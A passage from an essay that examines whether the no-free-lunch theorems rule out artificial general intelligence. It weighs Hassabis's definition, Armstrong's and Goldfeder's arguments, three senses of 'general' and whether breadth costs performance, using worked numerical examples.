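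Premise 1 doesn't match how Hassabis uses the term. In a January 2026 interview, reproduced in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, "and I mean all". He includes devising a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, and would add the physical skill of elite athletes. This list is extremely demanding, but it covers only a tiny part of the set of all computable tasks.

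Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that such a system isn't really general, but in ordinary English a general store doesn't have to sell everything. They also argue that words matter when they name a whole field's goal, because researchers who think people are fully general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to say which tasks a definition covers, but it doesn't make the definition contradictory.

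The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which few people would accept once they saw what it involved. Equal weights are impossible over infinitely many tasks. Over a finite set of all possible functions, they give nearly all the weight to functions with no pattern to learn. Failing to predict coin tosses would then count against an agent's intelligence as much as failing to understand speech.

Stuart Armstrong dismissed the theorems for a different reason in a 2014 forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He took them to show that no computable intelligence performs well in *all* environments, and called this uninteresting because we only need one that performs well in most. This answers the worst-case theorem but not the average one. Suppose a predictor must guess 20 yes-or-no events in a row, seeing each result before the next guess. There are about a million possible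 histories, and any given prediction rule gets at least 15 guesses right in only about 2% of them, so no rule does that well in most possible histories. Armstrong's reply works only if "most" means most of the cases that occur, or most of the weight under some unequal weighting.

Majumdar uses the equal-weights theorem only to argue that anyone making a claim about general learning must say which task distribution they mean. Some learners can still be much better than others on a given distribution.

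Premise 3 is the theorem, which is true under certain conditions. For agents that act in an environment, Hibbard's version requires that the environments never return to an earlier state.

Premise 4 is false. Suppose every agent averages 0.5 over all possible tasks, but only one task in a million ever occurs. One agent scores 0.5 on every task. Another scores 0.9 on the tasks that occur, so it must average about 0.4999996 on the rest. The second agent is far better at every task that occurs, and on the others it scores lower by less than one part in a million on average.

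The same calculation shows that the theorem doesn't force a trade-off between any two useful skills. An agent can improve at both protein folding and laundry as long as it gets worse at something else, which can be predicting patterns that never arise. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten cognitive domains that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which is consistent with the two models tying over all possible tasks.

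### Three meanings of "general"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "general" to mean several things. It could mean that no other agent does better at any task. No agent is general in this sense over all computable environments. For example, whatever code an agent tries first on the locks that jam after one wrong code, some other agent opens a lock that the first one jams. The no-free-lunch theorems also show that no search algorithm is best even on average over a set of functions closed under permutation.

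LeCun's chess example also concerns this meaning. Goldfeder and colleagues develop it by arguing that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess, since even an easily written program can beat him. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks human ability sets the upper limit, but it doesn't show that people can't learn chess.

"General" could also mean able to learn anything, given enough time and data. The theorems mostly limit how much an agent can infer from partial data. Over a finite set of inputs, such as the eight kinds of oatmeal, a learner that memorizes every example can eventually learn any fixed labelling.

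Endless sequences are different, because there is always something the learner hasn't seen. Putnam showed that for every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which all its predictions are wrong, however much data it has seen. If learning a sequence means eventually predicting it correctly, no computable agent can learn every computable sequence, even in principle. Hassabis's claim about learning "anything computable" is therefore too strong if taken literally, although a Turing machine can run the program that generates any such sequence if given it.

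The third meaning is good performance across a stated broad range of tasks. This is closest to how we talk about people, whom we call generally intelligent without checking whether they can echolocate or learn arbitrary computable functions. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a 2026 comment in *Nature* that argues AI has already reached human-level intelligence. The comment notes that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current language models provide.

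The theorems don't rule out generality in this sense unless the stated range has the symmetry they require. They do imply that an agent needs biases suited to the range, as Hassabis acknowledged. His own definition of AGI also has this form, but a system that lacks even one human capability fails it, however high its average performance. In Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he calls today's systems "jagged intelligences", which can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still make elementary mistakes on questions worded in a certain way.

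### What Turing machines leave out

Hassabis defines AGI by a range of human abilities, but he defended the generality of the brain by appealing to Turing machines. This argument proves much less than he needs, because a system can be capable of running any program without being intelligent. BF, the eight-instruction language used in the AIQ test, can express any program, and nobody would call it intelligent. A laptop with enough memory can also run any program without having learned anything.

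This ability also does not determine an agent's score under any given weights. One computer could run both of the opposite policies in the two-turn game, but the policies scored differently.

It also doesn't determine how long learning takes. Suppose a sequence of bits comes from some program of at most 100 bits that produces each term within a fixed number of steps. A learner can run all such programs, predict whatever the majority predicts, and discard the ones that turn out wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes before it predicts perfectly. The learner needs very little data, but it has to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, and a computer running a billion billion per second would take about 80,000 years to make its first prediction.

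Hassabis regards both the brain and modern AI systems as approximate Turing machines. But in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times, he said that the brain, unlike modern AI systems, doesn't need to take in the whole internet to understand things. If both are equally general in the Turing sense, that sense leaves out how much faster the brain learns, which is one of the most important differences between them.

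Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar criticism in reply to Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had endorsed Hassabis's post. They write that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, finite memory, time and attention restrict us to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true of every physical system, including their own adaptable AI. There are so many possible yes-or-no functions of 30 binary inputs that storing a typical one takes about a billion bits, and with 60 inputs it takes about a billion billion. Counting the functions a system can't represent therefore doesn't help us decide whether people or machines are general enough to be called generally intelligent.

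Hassabis's remark about the invention of chess is better evidence than his appeal to Turing machines. People have become good at science and aircraft design, which played no part in their evolution, so human learning extends well beyond the tasks that shaped it. There is a selection effect, because people choose games and sciences that suit human minds. But people have also made a lot of progress in physics and aerodynamics, which weren't designed to suit human minds.

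### Whether breadth costs too much

A narrower claim could still be true, that general intelligence is possible but so inefficient that specialists always outperform generalists. Armstrong raised this possibility after setting the theorems aside, asking what would follow if generalists were "pitifully inadequate" compared with specialists.

He illustrated it with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. An agent's power is the product of its three scores, which favours balance. But suppose agents with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) are equally hard to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided agent is the strongest. Combining two specialists might not help either. If putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), the result has a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 of either specialist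 alone.

Armstrong invented these numbers to show what a world without effective general intelligence could look like, though he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. He took the idea of such a world seriously partly because researchers since 1956 had repeatedly expected general intelligence and got narrow systems instead, such as chess programs. That history is weaker evidence now that a single language model can write programs, solve mathematical problems and discuss literature.

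In the comments, Wei Dai objected that if specialists were easier to produce, evolution should have filled the world's ecological and economic niches with them before people could move in. Instead, people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal specialised in either. Armstrong replied that evolution might not be a good guide, and that human power took a long time to develop because people had to build on earlier generations' work. Another commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be a skill-acquiring module that generates specialised modules for particular domains. Goldfeder and colleagues proposed something similar more than a decade later.

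Goldfeder and colleagues think that breadth leaves a system with fewer resources for each task. If it divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. They present this as another way of stating the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument about resources, and it assumes that effort on one task doesn't help with others.

Suppose h hours of practice bring an agent's score on a task to h/(h + 10), and the agent has 100 hours. If it spends them all on one task, it scores 0.91 on that task. If it divides them equally among ten unrelated tasks, it scores 0.50 on each, and its score on each approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. But suppose it spends half its time on skills that help with every task, such as reading, and divides the rest among the ten tasks. Each task then benefits from 55 hours of practice, and the agent scores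 0.85 on each. Its score never falls below 50/60, or 0.83, however many tasks there are.

How much breadth reduces performance therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but cite evidence that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. They take models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as a concession to specialisation. On any measure of behaviour, though, a system's generality depends on the range of tasks it can handle, even if it is made of specialists.

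Their main example is AlphaFold, a system built specifically to predict protein structures, which set a new standard for accuracy in 2021. They expect that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would be less accurate on proteins, unless it developed internal specialists. AlphaFold's success alone can't confirm this prediction. A direct test would give a specialist and a generalist the same protein data and computing power, then measure how much accuracy the generalist lost by also learning to fold laundry.
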